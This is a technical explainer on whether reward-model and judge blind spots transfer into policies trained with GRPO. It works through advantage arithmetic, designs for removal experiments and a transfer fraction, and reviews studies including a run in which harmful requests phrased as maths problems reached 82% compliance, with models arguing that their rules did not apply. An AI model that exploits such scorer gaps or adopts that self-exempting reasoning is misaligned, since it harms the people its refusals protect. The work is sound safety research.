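# Experiments testing whether reward-model blind spots transfer into trained policies

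## How a reward model's blind spot could reach the model it trains

Developers teach large language models to refuse harmful requests partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, each answer is scored, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Paying people to read millions of answers is impractical, so a second program, the reward model, scores them. Some of its mistakes follow a pattern. For example, it may score nearly any answer about financial fraud as acceptable, or miss harm whenever the request is written in a cipher. A blind spot is a describable kind of prompt or answer that the reward model systematically scores wrong, and its region is the set of all prompts or answers of that kind.

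To test whether a trained model inherits a reward model's blind spot, an experimenter can remove one region from the reward model, train one model against the complete version and another against the reduced one, and compare their compliance rates (the share of harmful requests to which each trained model gives harmful help) inside and outside that region. The possible results depend on how scores change a model's weights.

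### Policies, reward models and judges

The policy is the language model being trained, and a reward model is one of two kinds of scorer used to train it. Developers make a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, the score. It learns from preference labels, usually pairs of answers with the better one marked. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) gives the standard loss as −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and σ maps their difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. If the labels contain no examples of some kind of harm, the reward model's scores for that harm depend on how it generalises from the other examples.

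Some reward models learn from individually labelled answers rather than from preference pairs. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a separate helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs.

A judge is a language model or classifier that scores outputs directly, usually by following written instructions. Its blind spots come from gaps in those instructions or from its own weaknesses.

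Judges now supply the safety reward in the training of large models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one used to train a model with 501 billion parameters. The judge labels each answer by whether it helps, refuses or steers elsewhere, and a fixed rule turns the label into a pass or a fail. Refusing or steering away passes on a harmful request and fails on a harmless one, while helping does the reverse. The judge also gets context that depends on the task. For a jailbreak, which is a prompt built to slip past a model's refusals, it receives the plain request hidden behind the attack. Reflection added this context because it made the judge more accurate on encoded requests and on harmful requests placed among innocent questions, where a judge without it could easily have a blind spot. Safety tasks made up only 5% of the training mixture. Over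 the reinforcement learning stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and help with harmless ones fell by 10.5%.

### One step of GRPO

Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes as follows. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. The scorer gives each answer a reward r. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer stands above or below the rest of its group:

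$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Here m is the mean of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from changing a token's probability.

Suppose the prompt asks for help with a fraud and the policy samples eight answers (G = 8), of which six help and two refuse. A working safety scorer gives each harmful answer 0 and each refusal 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each harmful answer has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes the policy slightly more likely to refuse this prompt.

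Training also applies a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of a reference model, usually the policy before this training. GRPO adds this penalty directly to the loss rather than including it in the advantages. The penalty's weight varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which further weakened the limit on drift from the original model.

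### Silent, permissive and inverted blind spots

A scorer can err by rewarding a bad answer (a false accept) or by failing to reward a good one (a false rejection). These errors need not be equally common. When Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) checked a commercial safety judge against human labels in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, all of its confident errors were false accepts.

A blind spot's effect on the policy depends on how these errors combine within one group. In a silent blind spot, harmful answers and refusals get the same score. In a permissive one, they get the same safety score, but another part of the reward favors helpfulness. In an inverted one, harmful answers score higher than refusals. The table shows how the same eight answers are scored in each case. For the permissive case, it assumes that every answer gets a safety score of 1, plus a helpfulness score of 0.8 for a harmful answer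 or 0.2 for a refusal.

| Scorer on this prompt | Reward, six harmful answers | Reward, two refusals | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage, harmful answers | Advantage, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Silent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.65 | 0.26 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Inverted | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

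In the silent row every numerator is zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the result is zero rather than an error. The policy therefore learns nothing from this group, and the same would be true if the scorer had failed all eight answers.

Even a perfect scorer gives every answer in a group the same score, and so an advantage of zero, when the answers are all refusals or all harmful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, show that if the policy refuses a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers contains both refusals and harmful answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01. A policy that almost always helps with some kind of crime therefore gets little correction even from a scorer with no blind spot there, so an experimenter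 who sees no learning in a region cannot assume that the scorer is at fault. Chen and colleagues also point out that when the advantages vanish, the KL penalty still holds the policy near the reference model, and an entropy bonus, which some versions of GRPO include to keep answers varied, still spreads probability over different answers whether or not they are safe. In their runs on hard prompts, the harmful answers persisted and grew more diverse.

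The permissive row is perhaps surprising, because its advantages match those of the inverted row exactly, even though nothing in the reward favours harm as such and the helpfulness scores of harmful answers and refusals differ by only 0.6. The match occurs because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A gap of 0.06 would have given the same result, provided that other variation in the scores didn't obscure it. The same helpfulness term does no damage under a working safety scorer, where refusals would still score higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.8 for harmful answers. The permissive and inverted cases differ once answers vary in quality. A permissive blind spot rewards usefulness, so a refusal that offers real information might outscore a sloppy harmful answer, whereas an inverted one rewards the harm itself.

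Permissive blind spots can reach the policy through misclassified prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* sorts each general query into a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and applies only that dataset's reward. A response to a harmful prompt in the helpfulness dataset would therefore earn reward for helpfulness with no safety score to offset it. Chen and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, don't apply the helpfulness term to prompts labeled harmful, but this prevents the problem only when the labels are correct. For prompts labeled benign, Chen and colleagues use the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, utility and honesty scores, so complying with a mislabeled harmful request still earns little reward as long as the safety score is accurate.

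A labeling error could also create an inverted blind spot in Beam's pass rule. If a harmful request were labeled "harmless", the rule would pass the answer that helps and fail the refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no count of such errors.

An inverted scorer has its strongest effect on rare behaviour. If a policy already refuses well, so that seven of eight answers refuse and one gives harmful help, the harmful answer's advantage is +2.65 and each refusal's is −0.38. Training then strongly reinforces the one harmful answer. If all eight answers refuse, there is no harmful answer to reinforce.

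Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put silence and inversion on one scale. They subtract the share of bad answers that earn reward from the share of good answers that do, and call the difference J. A perfect scorer has J = 1, a silent one J = 0 and a fully inverted one J = −1. For a simplified policy whose answers are either good or bad, they derive how the share p of bad answers changes during GRPO:

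$$\dot p = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so bad answers die out when J is above zero, stay equally common when it is zero, and take over when it is below zero. Experiments on Python programming with a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and artificial noise in the rewards showed the same reversal. Under this equation, training also cannot introduce an answer that the policy never gives, because p does not change when it is exactly 0 or 1.

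That noise was artificial and not confined to one topic, whereas a blind spot concentrates errors in one region, so J has to be calculated separately for each region. Suppose a scorer rewards 95% of refusals everywhere and 5% of harmful answers, except in one region containing a tenth of the harmful answers, where it rewards 95% of them. Its overall J is high, at 0.81, but its J inside the region is zero. If the scorer still catches a little of the harm in the region, J stays slightly positive there, and in the model of Rad and colleagues the policy eventually learns to refuse there too, only later. Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, so a region where the policy was learning slowly would look like one where it never learned.

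### Three possible outcomes

This arithmetic applies only to groups drawn from inside the region. Updates from other prompts change the same policy weights, so behaviour on fraud prompts can change even when their advantage is zero. An experiment could find that refusal learned elsewhere extends to the region, that the gap stays inside the region, or that compliance spreads beyond it. The transfer fraction is the share of the safety gain inside the region that disappears when the scorer no longer covers it. It is near zero if refusal extends to the region and near one if the whole gap remains.

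Refusal might extend to the blind spot because different kinds of harmful answer share a mechanism. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights that most supported harmful answers in one category, excluded any that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters was enough. Deleting the weights they found with malware requests also sharply reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, even though they had kept the test category out of the data used to find the weights. If training against malware changes the same weights, the policy's behaviour on fraud could improve even if the reward model gave no useful scores on fraud. But the experiment deleted weights rather than using reinforcement learning, and a policy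 can also learn to refuse by recognising a topic. Orgad and colleagues found that recognising harm is separable from producing it, since their pruned models could still identify harmful requests and explain the risks.

Uneven coverage in ordinary safety training offers some evidence that a gap can stay local in the trained policy. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted prompts into harm categories and compared how often models gave harmful answers after direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In categories that made up less than 5% of the training data, 29.7% of answers were harmful, against 16.5% in the better-covered categories. For example, the rate was 32.6% for economic harm, which made up 3.4% of the data, and 8.3% for physical harm, which made up 12.2%. Refusal therefore did not carry over fully to the rarer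 categories, but the comparison is only suggestive, because no category was deliberately removed and the rare ones may be harder. The KL penalty is another reason to expect a local gap. On prompts where the reward model gives no signal, the penalty is often the only remaining influence on the policy, and it pulls the policy back towards a reference model that may have complied with harmful requests.

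Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated settings, gives reason to expect that behaviour learned through a blind spot would spread. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced this effect when graders rewarded incorrect answers on narrow datasets, and that the effect was stronger in models without safety training. The shared weights that Orgad and colleagues found would help explain this, since weights that let refusal spread between categories could also let compliance spread. Harmless habits can spread too. After Reflection trained Beam on tasks that required follow-up questions to a simulated customer, the model began to ask unnecessary ones in other conversations until two extra graders penalised them.

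In these precedents, training rewarded the unwanted behaviour, so they are a better guide to permissive and inverted blind spots than to silent ones. The graders that rewarded incorrect answers also lacked the correctly scored categories that a scorer with a single blind spot would have, and which would push the model the other way. Bad behaviour learned in a narrow setting also does not always become broad. Puri and Prakash cite 2026 work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn the bad behaviour narrowly under a KL penalty, although the broad version fits the training data better for the same size of change to the weights.

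A blind spot can also spread within the reward model, before any policy trains against it. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two strong reward models, each on 1,000 pairs of answers to either medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer marked as better. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B had never preferred the harmful answer in their test pairs. After fine-tuning, it did so in 86.0% to 97.3% of pairs from the seven domains it had not trained on, while its overall score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points. An experimenter who plants an inverted blind spot this way may therefore get a reward model that is wrong almost everywhere. In that case, compliance outside the intended region would not be evidence that the policy had generalised.

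## Removing a harm category or attack style and measuring the effect

The direct experiment trains two policies from the same starting weights, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, but with different scorers. The full arm's scorer covers every kind of harm, while the gap arm's scorer leaves out one harm category or attack style. If the gap arm then complies with more harmful requests, the omission is the likely cause.

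### The experiment step by step

The experimenter first chooses a region, say financial fraud, and labels every prompt as inside or outside it. The labeling is hard because harm categories overlap. A request for a phishing email is both fraud and cybercrime, and if it stays in the scorer's training data as cybercrime, the scorer will still learn about fraud from it. Orgad and colleagues had the same problem when they tested whether the weights behind one kind of harm also produced another. They had a language model list every category that applied to each prompt, kept the prompts that belonged to the first category but not the second, and then checked by hand that none belonged to the second. Filtering like this can leave very little data, and they ran a comparison only when at least 50 prompts remained.

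The next step, before any training, is to remove the harm category or attack style and check that the removal worked. The order matters because training takes the most compute and its result is meaningless if the removal failed.

The experimenter then trains both arms with the fraud prompts still in the pool. Without them, the experiment would measure the effect of never training the policy on fraud prompts, rather than the effect of a scorer that scores fraud incorrectly. It would also hide the most dangerous cases, because permissive and inverted blind spots can't affect the policy if those prompts never come up.

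Finally, the untrained policy and both trained policies answer new prompts from inside and outside the region. A reference judge that covers fraud must count the harmful answers, because the gap scorer would pass them.

### Harm categories and attack styles

Harm categories group requests by content, while attack styles group them by wording. Requests written in cipher, for example, share an attack style whatever harm they ask for, as do requests posed as scenes from a novel. The experiment follows the same steps for both, but the results don't mean quite the same thing.

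With an attack style, the experimenter can write each harmful request both plainly and in that style, and compare the same request inside and outside the removed region. This is not possible with a harm category such as fraud, because the requests outside it are different requests, which may be easier or harder for the policy to refuse for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

Removing a harm category also leaves the scorer with no examples of that harm in any wording, whereas removing an attack style leaves plenty of examples of the harm in plain words. A scorer trained without the style may therefore still recognise a harmful answer, even when it fails to detect that the request is harmful.

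Some scorers are not given the request. The formula for the safety reward in *DeepSeek-R1* takes only the response as input, so that reward model cannot distinguish a disguised request from a plain one unless the disguise carries over into the response. Deleting labels for a style of request would therefore have no effect on it. By contrast, the judge that Reflection used to train Beam receives the plain request behind each jailbreak. An experimenter could give such a judge a blind spot by withholding that context for one style of jailbreak.

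### Three ways to remove the region

If a reward model learned from labelled answers, the experimenter can delete every label in the region and retrain the model. Many natural blind spots probably arise in a similar way, because nobody collected the data. However, the experimenter doesn't control what the retrained model infers about fraud from the remaining categories.

If the judge follows written instructions, the experimenter can remove a harm category by deleting the instructions that cover it. Some developers already write separate instructions for each category. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method in which every prompt has a safety category, such as "Privacy" or "Illicit Wrongdoing", and each category has its own written specification of which outputs are safe. Deleting one specification is quick and doesn't require retraining the judge. But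 the judge is a language model that has also learned what harm looks like from other training, so it may still give low scores to outputs that help with fraud, even when its instructions no longer mention fraud.

The most direct option is to overwrite verdicts by rule. The scorer runs as usual, but code replaces its result whenever the prompt carries the region's label. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, did this on factual questions, setting a grader's verdicts on twelve training answers by hand. The rule also lets the experimenter choose the kind of blind spot. Passing every answer makes it silent, adding a helpfulness score to that fixed pass makes it permissive, and swapping pass and fail makes it inverted. This method is less realistic because natural blind spots lack the sharp boundaries of a rule.

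| Method | Scorers it suits | Resulting blind spot | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting labels | Reward models, after retraining | Depends on what the scorer infers from other categories | The scorer still recognises the harm |
| Deleting a clause | Judges with written instructions | Depends on the judge's own idea of harm | The judge ignores the deletion, or its other verdicts shift |
| Overwriting verdicts | Any scorer | Whichever kind the experimenter chooses | Sharper edges than a natural blind spot |

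Reversing the labels is a poor substitute for deleting them, because the reversal can spread well beyond the region, as it did for Puri and Prakash.

### Checking that the removal worked

A scorer can still recognise a harm after every example of it is removed from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested this with a small classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The researchers randomly picked four of the 16 risk topics in its training data, deleted every example of them, and trained a second classifier on the rest. They compared the two classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe. The score rose from 98.7 to 100.0 on violence, stayed at 98.9 on false information, and fell from 89.9 to 88.9 on fraud and illegal activity. The only large drop was on copyright,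 from 87.3 to 62.2.

An experimenter who deleted the fraud labels from this classifier's training data would have two scorers that detect fraud almost equally well. Policies trained against either scorer would learn to refuse fraud, which would suggest that blind spots don't transfer even though the deletion never created one. This classifier reads prompts and not answers, so the figures may not carry over exactly to reward models. But a large reward model starts from a language model that already encodes a great deal about fraud, so it seems more likely than this classifier to fill the gap.

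Removing an attack style from the training data can also have little effect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that try to extract a developer's hidden instructions from a chatbot. The researchers left one of four attack families out of training at a time, then tested the detector on the missing family. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, and 99.9% in the worst case, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which probably helped.

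Results like these may also depend on where the test prompts come from, since a classifier can learn the quirks of a dataset as well as the features of an attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore compares leaving out an attack category with leaving out a whole dataset, so that in the second case the classifier has seen nothing from the source of its test prompts. It makes sense for a removal check to include some test prompts from a source that the scorer never trained on.

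Judges often keep flagging content after the rule against it is deleted, too. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave guard models a list of rules and a set of unsafe examples, then deleted only the rule that each example broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, called the examples safe 64% of the time, or 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to apply rules supplied by the user, did so only 36% of the time. In examples from *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), several image guardrails also kept their decision when the policy changed but the image did not. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half of the harm categories from guard models' lists and found that most models had trouble telling whether a harm fell under any remaining category.

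Suppose a judge like DynaGuard-8B still rejected 64% of the harmful answers in the region and accepted every refusal. The measure J from Rad and colleagues would then be 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 in that region, so the policy would still learn to refuse there, but more slowly.

The opposite failure is a removal that damages the scorer elsewhere. Deleting a clause changes the policy's wording and the positions of the clauses after it, and either kind of change can alter a judge's verdicts. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek judge rated an AI agent's action safe in all three runs, then unsafe after the researchers replaced some words of the policy with synonyms. When Li and colleagues shuffled the list of rules, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

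Retraining a reward model carries a similar risk. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained one to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The labels did not favour harmful answers, yet the model went from never preferring the harmful answer in their test pairs to preferring it in 9.5% of them. The average margin between the two scores fell from about 37 to about 3.

To check the removal, the experimenter should run the full scorer and the gap scorer on the same harmful answers and refusals, both inside and outside the region. The untrained policy should write most of these responses, because its outputs are the first ones scored in training. For a silent blind spot, the removal worked if the gap scorer no longer separates harmful answers from refusals inside the region (J near zero) and agrees with the full scorer outside it. If a deletion fails this check, the experimenter can use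 a rule to overwrite the remaining correct verdicts.

### The transfer fraction

Three compliance rates, all from prompts inside the region, give the transfer fraction:

$$\text{transfer fraction} = \frac{\text{gap arm} - \text{full arm}}{\text{untrained} - \text{full arm}}$$

In an invented example, the policy complies with 40% of harmful fraud requests before training. The full arm reduces this to 4%, a gain of 36 points. The gap arm reduces it only to 31%, 27 points worse than the full arm. The transfer fraction is 27/36 = 0.75, so removing fraud from the scorer's coverage eliminated three quarters of the safety gain on fraud. The other quarter survived, presumably because refusal learned on other harms carried over to fraud.

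Outside the region, the full arm complies with 5% of harmful requests and the gap arm with 7%, so the damage is mostly local. The two-point difference could be chance or a slight spread of the damage beyond the region, and telling which would require repeated runs.

A value of 0 means that the gap arm refuses fraud as often as the full arm does, so the policy did not inherit the blind spot. A value of 1 means that the gap arm complies as often as it did before training, which is compatible with a scorer that gave no training signal about fraud in either direction. A value above 1 means that the policy complies with fraud requests more often than it did before training. If the gap arm in the example had ended at 58%, the fraction would be 54/36 = 1.5. Permissive and inverted blind spots can cause this increase directly, but a silent one could cause it only through other prompts, for example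 if rewards for helpfulness on ordinary requests weakened the policy's refusals.

The fraction depends on when training stops, since slow learning inside the region keeps lowering it. It also becomes unstable when the starting compliance rate leaves little room for full coverage to improve the policy. If the policy starts at 6% and the full arm reaches 4%, one extra point of compliance in the gap arm moves the fraction by 0.5. The compliance rates should always appear beside the fraction.

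### Estimates from supervised training

Some real figures fit this formula, although they come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers and no scorer is involved. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned only to be helpful and gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests. They wrote four constitutions, sets of principles for a model to follow, and produced safe training answers from each. The broad models trained on examples from many harm categories. The narrow models trained on the same number of safety examples from a single category, either harassment (with anything about weapons filtered out) or illegal activity (with anything about misinformation filtered out).

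Treating the broad model as the full arm and the narrow model as the gap arm gives a transfer fraction for each constitution. Before training, the harmful answer rate was 90.7% on misinformation and 97.6% on chemical and biological weapons.

| Constitution | Misinformation, broad | Misinformation, narrow | Fraction | Weapons, broad | Weapons, narrow | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.1% | 13.3% | 0.11 | 8.6% | 44.3% | 0.40 |
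| Subordinate to humans | 24.1% | 28.9% | 0.07 | 10.5% | 44.3% | 0.39 |
| Consequentialist | 5.2% | 24.4% | 0.22 | 13.8% | 31.9% | 0.22 |
| Deontological | 3.0% | 15.2% | 0.14 | 7.6% | 36.7% | 0.32 |

In every case, most of the safety gain reached a category that the model had never trained on. This is only indirect evidence that a blind spot in a reward model would do limited damage, because the comparison differs from the direct experiment in two ways. The narrow models learned from a single category, whereas a gap arm would learn from all categories but one, so these fractions may overstate the damage. The narrow models also saw no prompts from the missing category during training, so they were never rewarded for harmful answers about weapons, as they would be by a permissive or inverted scorer. For those blind spots, the fractions probably understate the damage.

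*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) switched off parts of a safety policy more deliberately. Pathmanathan and Huang trained a second network to produce small add-on weights for a reasoning model, depending on which safety policies were active. For each harmful prompt, they collected one answer the model wrote with the relevant policy in its context and one it wrote without the policy. They then used supervised training, followed by preference training, to teach the combined system to give the first kind of answer when the policy was active and the second kind when it was inactive.

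The larger of the two models gave safe answers 80.0% of the time before training and 97.6% after training with every policy on. With the relevant policy off, it gave safe answers 90.9% of the time, but the researchers measured this after the supervised stage alone, so the difference is only a rough guide. Safety fell less in categories such as physical violence, where the original model already refused. When the researchers switched off the policy on sexual content, the model reasoned about that policy less often, but its answers stayed safe.

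This training taught the gap directly, since the preference data marked the answer written without the policy as better whenever the policy was off. It therefore can't show whether a gap would appear on its own. It does suggest removing a harm category or attack style where the model often complies before training, because refusals the model has already learned can otherwise hide the effect of the removal.

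### The nearest reinforcement-learning run

A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no reinforcement-learning run that removed a harm category or an attack style from an otherwise working scorer and compared the result with that of a full-coverage scorer. Yue and Vance considered a refusal task, but their judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories.

The closest experiment concerns an attack style. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a mixture of ordinary chat, borderline requests and harmful requests. Each request appeared twice per training step, once as written and once as a maths problem. The reward penalised compliance with harmful requests in their plain form. A helpfulness judge scored everything else and rewarded compliant, thorough answers, including answers to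 the same harmful requests written as maths problems.

After 60 steps of this training, the share of 313 new harmful requests in the maths style that the model gave seriously harmful answers to rose from 8% to 82%. It gave no harmful answers to the plain versions at the start and almost none afterwards. The effect spread somewhat to requests rewritten as code, but hardly at all to requests framed as a story or beginning with "Hypothetically".

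The policy thus learned the inverted region almost completely and mostly kept the behaviour inside it, even though the harmful content was the same inside and outside. Correct scoring of the plain requests probably helped to confine the behaviour, and a gap arm would also include that correct scoring. Without such an opposing reward, the behaviour can spread much more widely. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found that rewarding harm in one category produced compliance across categories.

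Prior safety training slowed the learning but didn't stop it. Khursheed and colleagues also trained models to follow a written constitution that included a rule against causing harm. These models at first gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of the maths requests, but they reached 60% after 60 steps and had roughly caught up with the ordinary model after 120. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed the learning about as much, so the rule itself does not explain the delay. The written reasoning before 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

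Nobody trained the model with correct scores on the maths requests, so the run has no full arm and gives no proper transfer fraction. Even if full coverage had reduced harmful answers to zero, the fraction would be about 10, which mostly reflects how rarely the model complied at the start. The reward also explicitly favoured compliance, and the maths style made up half of each training batch, a setup that Khursheed and colleagues call very contrived. The run shows how far a policy can follow a scorer that rewards harm in one style. It did not test a scorer that merely fails to detect harm, which would give the policy much less to follow.

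## Twelve rejected answers that cost a model a whole category

Unlike Khursheed and colleagues, Yue and Vance had a comparison arm. They altered the verdicts on twelve of 750 training questions, kept everything else fixed, and trained policies with and without the change. Their experiment is the closest available causal test of whether a blind spot transfers, but it used trivia questions rather than harmful requests. The policies trained with the blind spot learned to refuse questions they could have answered.

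### A reward for saying "I don't know"

Yue and Vance completed 814 GRPO runs with two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Llama) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Qwen). In each run, they trained the policy on 750 questions from one of three public datasets (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open) and tested it on about 750 others. They prompted the policy to give a short answer, or to reply "I don't know" if it did not know.

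An answer earned 1 if the scorer accepted it and 0 if the scorer rejected it. "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Answering therefore earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the scorer was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run lasted 120 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight sampled answers per question, and each question came up about five times.

A single verdict can reverse what the policy learns from a question. Suppose six of the eight samples give the right answer and two say "I don't know". If the scorer accepts the right answer, the rewards are 1 and 0.5, and the advantages are +0.58 for answering and −1.73 for refusing. If the scorer rejects it, the rewards are 0 and 0.5, and the advantages become −0.58 and +1.73. These advantages match those for the working and inverted safety scorers. Rejecting right answers is an inverted blind spot in this task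 because the worse response, withholding a known answer, gets the higher reward.

### How a threshold makes a judge strict

Five open-weight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters served as judges. Each read a question and a proposed answer, without a reference answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether the proposed answer was correct. The score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and the judge accepted any answer that scored above a threshold.

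The default threshold of 0.5 was too lenient to teach abstention. The Qwen judge, which is built on Qwen3.5-9B and is a different model from the Qwen policy, accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers to PopQA questions, and Llama learned to answer almost everything. Instructing the judge to say "Yes" only when certain barely helped, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold. The judge accepts as many answers as the dataset's answer key does at what they call the key-matched threshold, and only about 35% at the strictest threshold.

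A judge that accepts only 37% of all answers must reject many right ones, however accurate it is. About 83% of Llama's sampled answers to the PopQA training questions were right, according to the answer key or a second check by Claude Sonnet. Even if every answer the judge accepted were right, it would still reject 1 − 0.37/0.83, or about 55%, of the right ones. The threshold determines roughly how many right answers the judge rejects, but not which ones. For example, the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, and the strict threshold was 0.98.

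### Losing the capitals of former states

Yue and Vance noticed that the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. They wrote a test on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones before running any model on it, and kept all its questions out of training. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 present-day ones. Qwen correctly answered 149 former-state questions and 63 present-day ones.

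The PopQA training set contained 17 questions about former-state capitals, and each policy answered 12 of them correctly. The table shows Llama's results as the Qwen judge became stricter. The last column counts only capitals that Llama had answered correctly before training.

| Judge's threshold | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Rejected among the twelve | Unseen former-state capitals refused |
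|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 80% | 13% | 49% | 2 | 0% |
| 0.80 (key-matched) | 64% | 26% | 18% | 6 | 42% |
| 0.94 | 49% | 42% | 6% | 8 | 88% |
| 0.98 (strict) | 37% | 56% | 2% | 11 | 98% |

The refusals were largely confined to questions about the capitals of former states. At the strict threshold, Llama refused only 1% of questions about present-day capitals. With three other judges, it refused 89% to 94% of the former-state questions and at most 6% of the present-day ones. Qwen refused 53% to 82% of the former-state questions across the four judges.

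Strictness alone explains part of this. As a control, Yue and Vance used the answer key but rejected right answers at random, choosing the rate so that the policies refused about as often overall. Llama then lost 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen 19%. The judges' choice of which answers to reject accounts for the rest. That choice barely changed the overall figures. Across all three datasets, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for those trained with random rejections. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, did not help. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and Llama lost 95% of the category and Qwen 85%.

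The results at the key-matched threshold were much less stable. With the Qwen judge, Llama lost an average of 42% of the category, but the five runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With the Mistral judge, the average was 38% and the runs ranged from 24% to 67%. With the Gemma and OLMo judges, the losses were only 3% and 7%.

### Changing only the twelve verdicts

The judges also disagree on hundreds of other questions, so comparing them can't show that the twelve answers caused the loss. To isolate the twelve, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in training with a fixed list of the questions on which the strict Mistral judge had rejected the untrained policy's right answers. Wrong answers earned a reward at random, at the judge's usual rate. Policies trained this way refused 96% (Llama) and 77% (Qwen) of the questions about former-state capitals, at least as many as policies trained with the live judge.

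They then edited the list so that it rejected none, four, eight or all of the twelve correct answers about former states. A separate experiment at the key-matched threshold did the same with a copy of the Qwen judge's rejections, but tested only none and all twelve. The table shows the share of unseen former-state capitals refused after training, with individual runs in brackets.

| Policy and threshold | None rejected | Four rejected | Eight rejected | All twelve rejected |
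|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, key-matched | 5% (0, 1, 13) | not run | not run | 90% (79, 93, 100) |
| Llama, strict | 31% (9, 54) | 85% (79, 91) | 91% (89, 93) | 97% (95, 98) |
| Qwen, strict | 15% (12, 17) | 41% (34, 48) | 81% (78, 83) | 76% (67, 85) |

The key-matched result is the most convincing. Every run with the twelve answers rejected lost far more of the category than any run with them accepted. The policies that lost the category also refused fewer questions overall (6%, compared with 8%) and only 2% of those about present-day capitals. Their average reward on new questions, scored by the answer key, was 71.4 out of 100, compared with 74.1 for the others. Someone watching only those totals would see a slightly worse model but not which questions it had stopped answering.

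The strict experiment is harder to interpret because the rest of the scorer still rejects so many right answers. Even with all twelve accepted, one Llama run lost 54% of the category. Yue and Vance had expected an average loss of at most 25% in this condition, but it was 31%. Llama lost 57% under random rejections at a similar overall refusal rate, so accepting the twelve did reduce the loss somewhat. Rejecting four of them raised the loss to 85%. Qwen's loss stopped growing after eight rejections, and two runs per condition are too few to tell whether the small drop from 81% to 76% is meaningful.

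This is the two-arm design described earlier, with a rule overwriting verdicts. The transfer fraction doesn't apply because there was no safety gain to lose. The plain difference between the arms is more useful, and for Llama it was 85 points at the key-matched threshold. That difference came from 1.6% of the training questions, or roughly 490 of the 30,720 answers sampled in a run.

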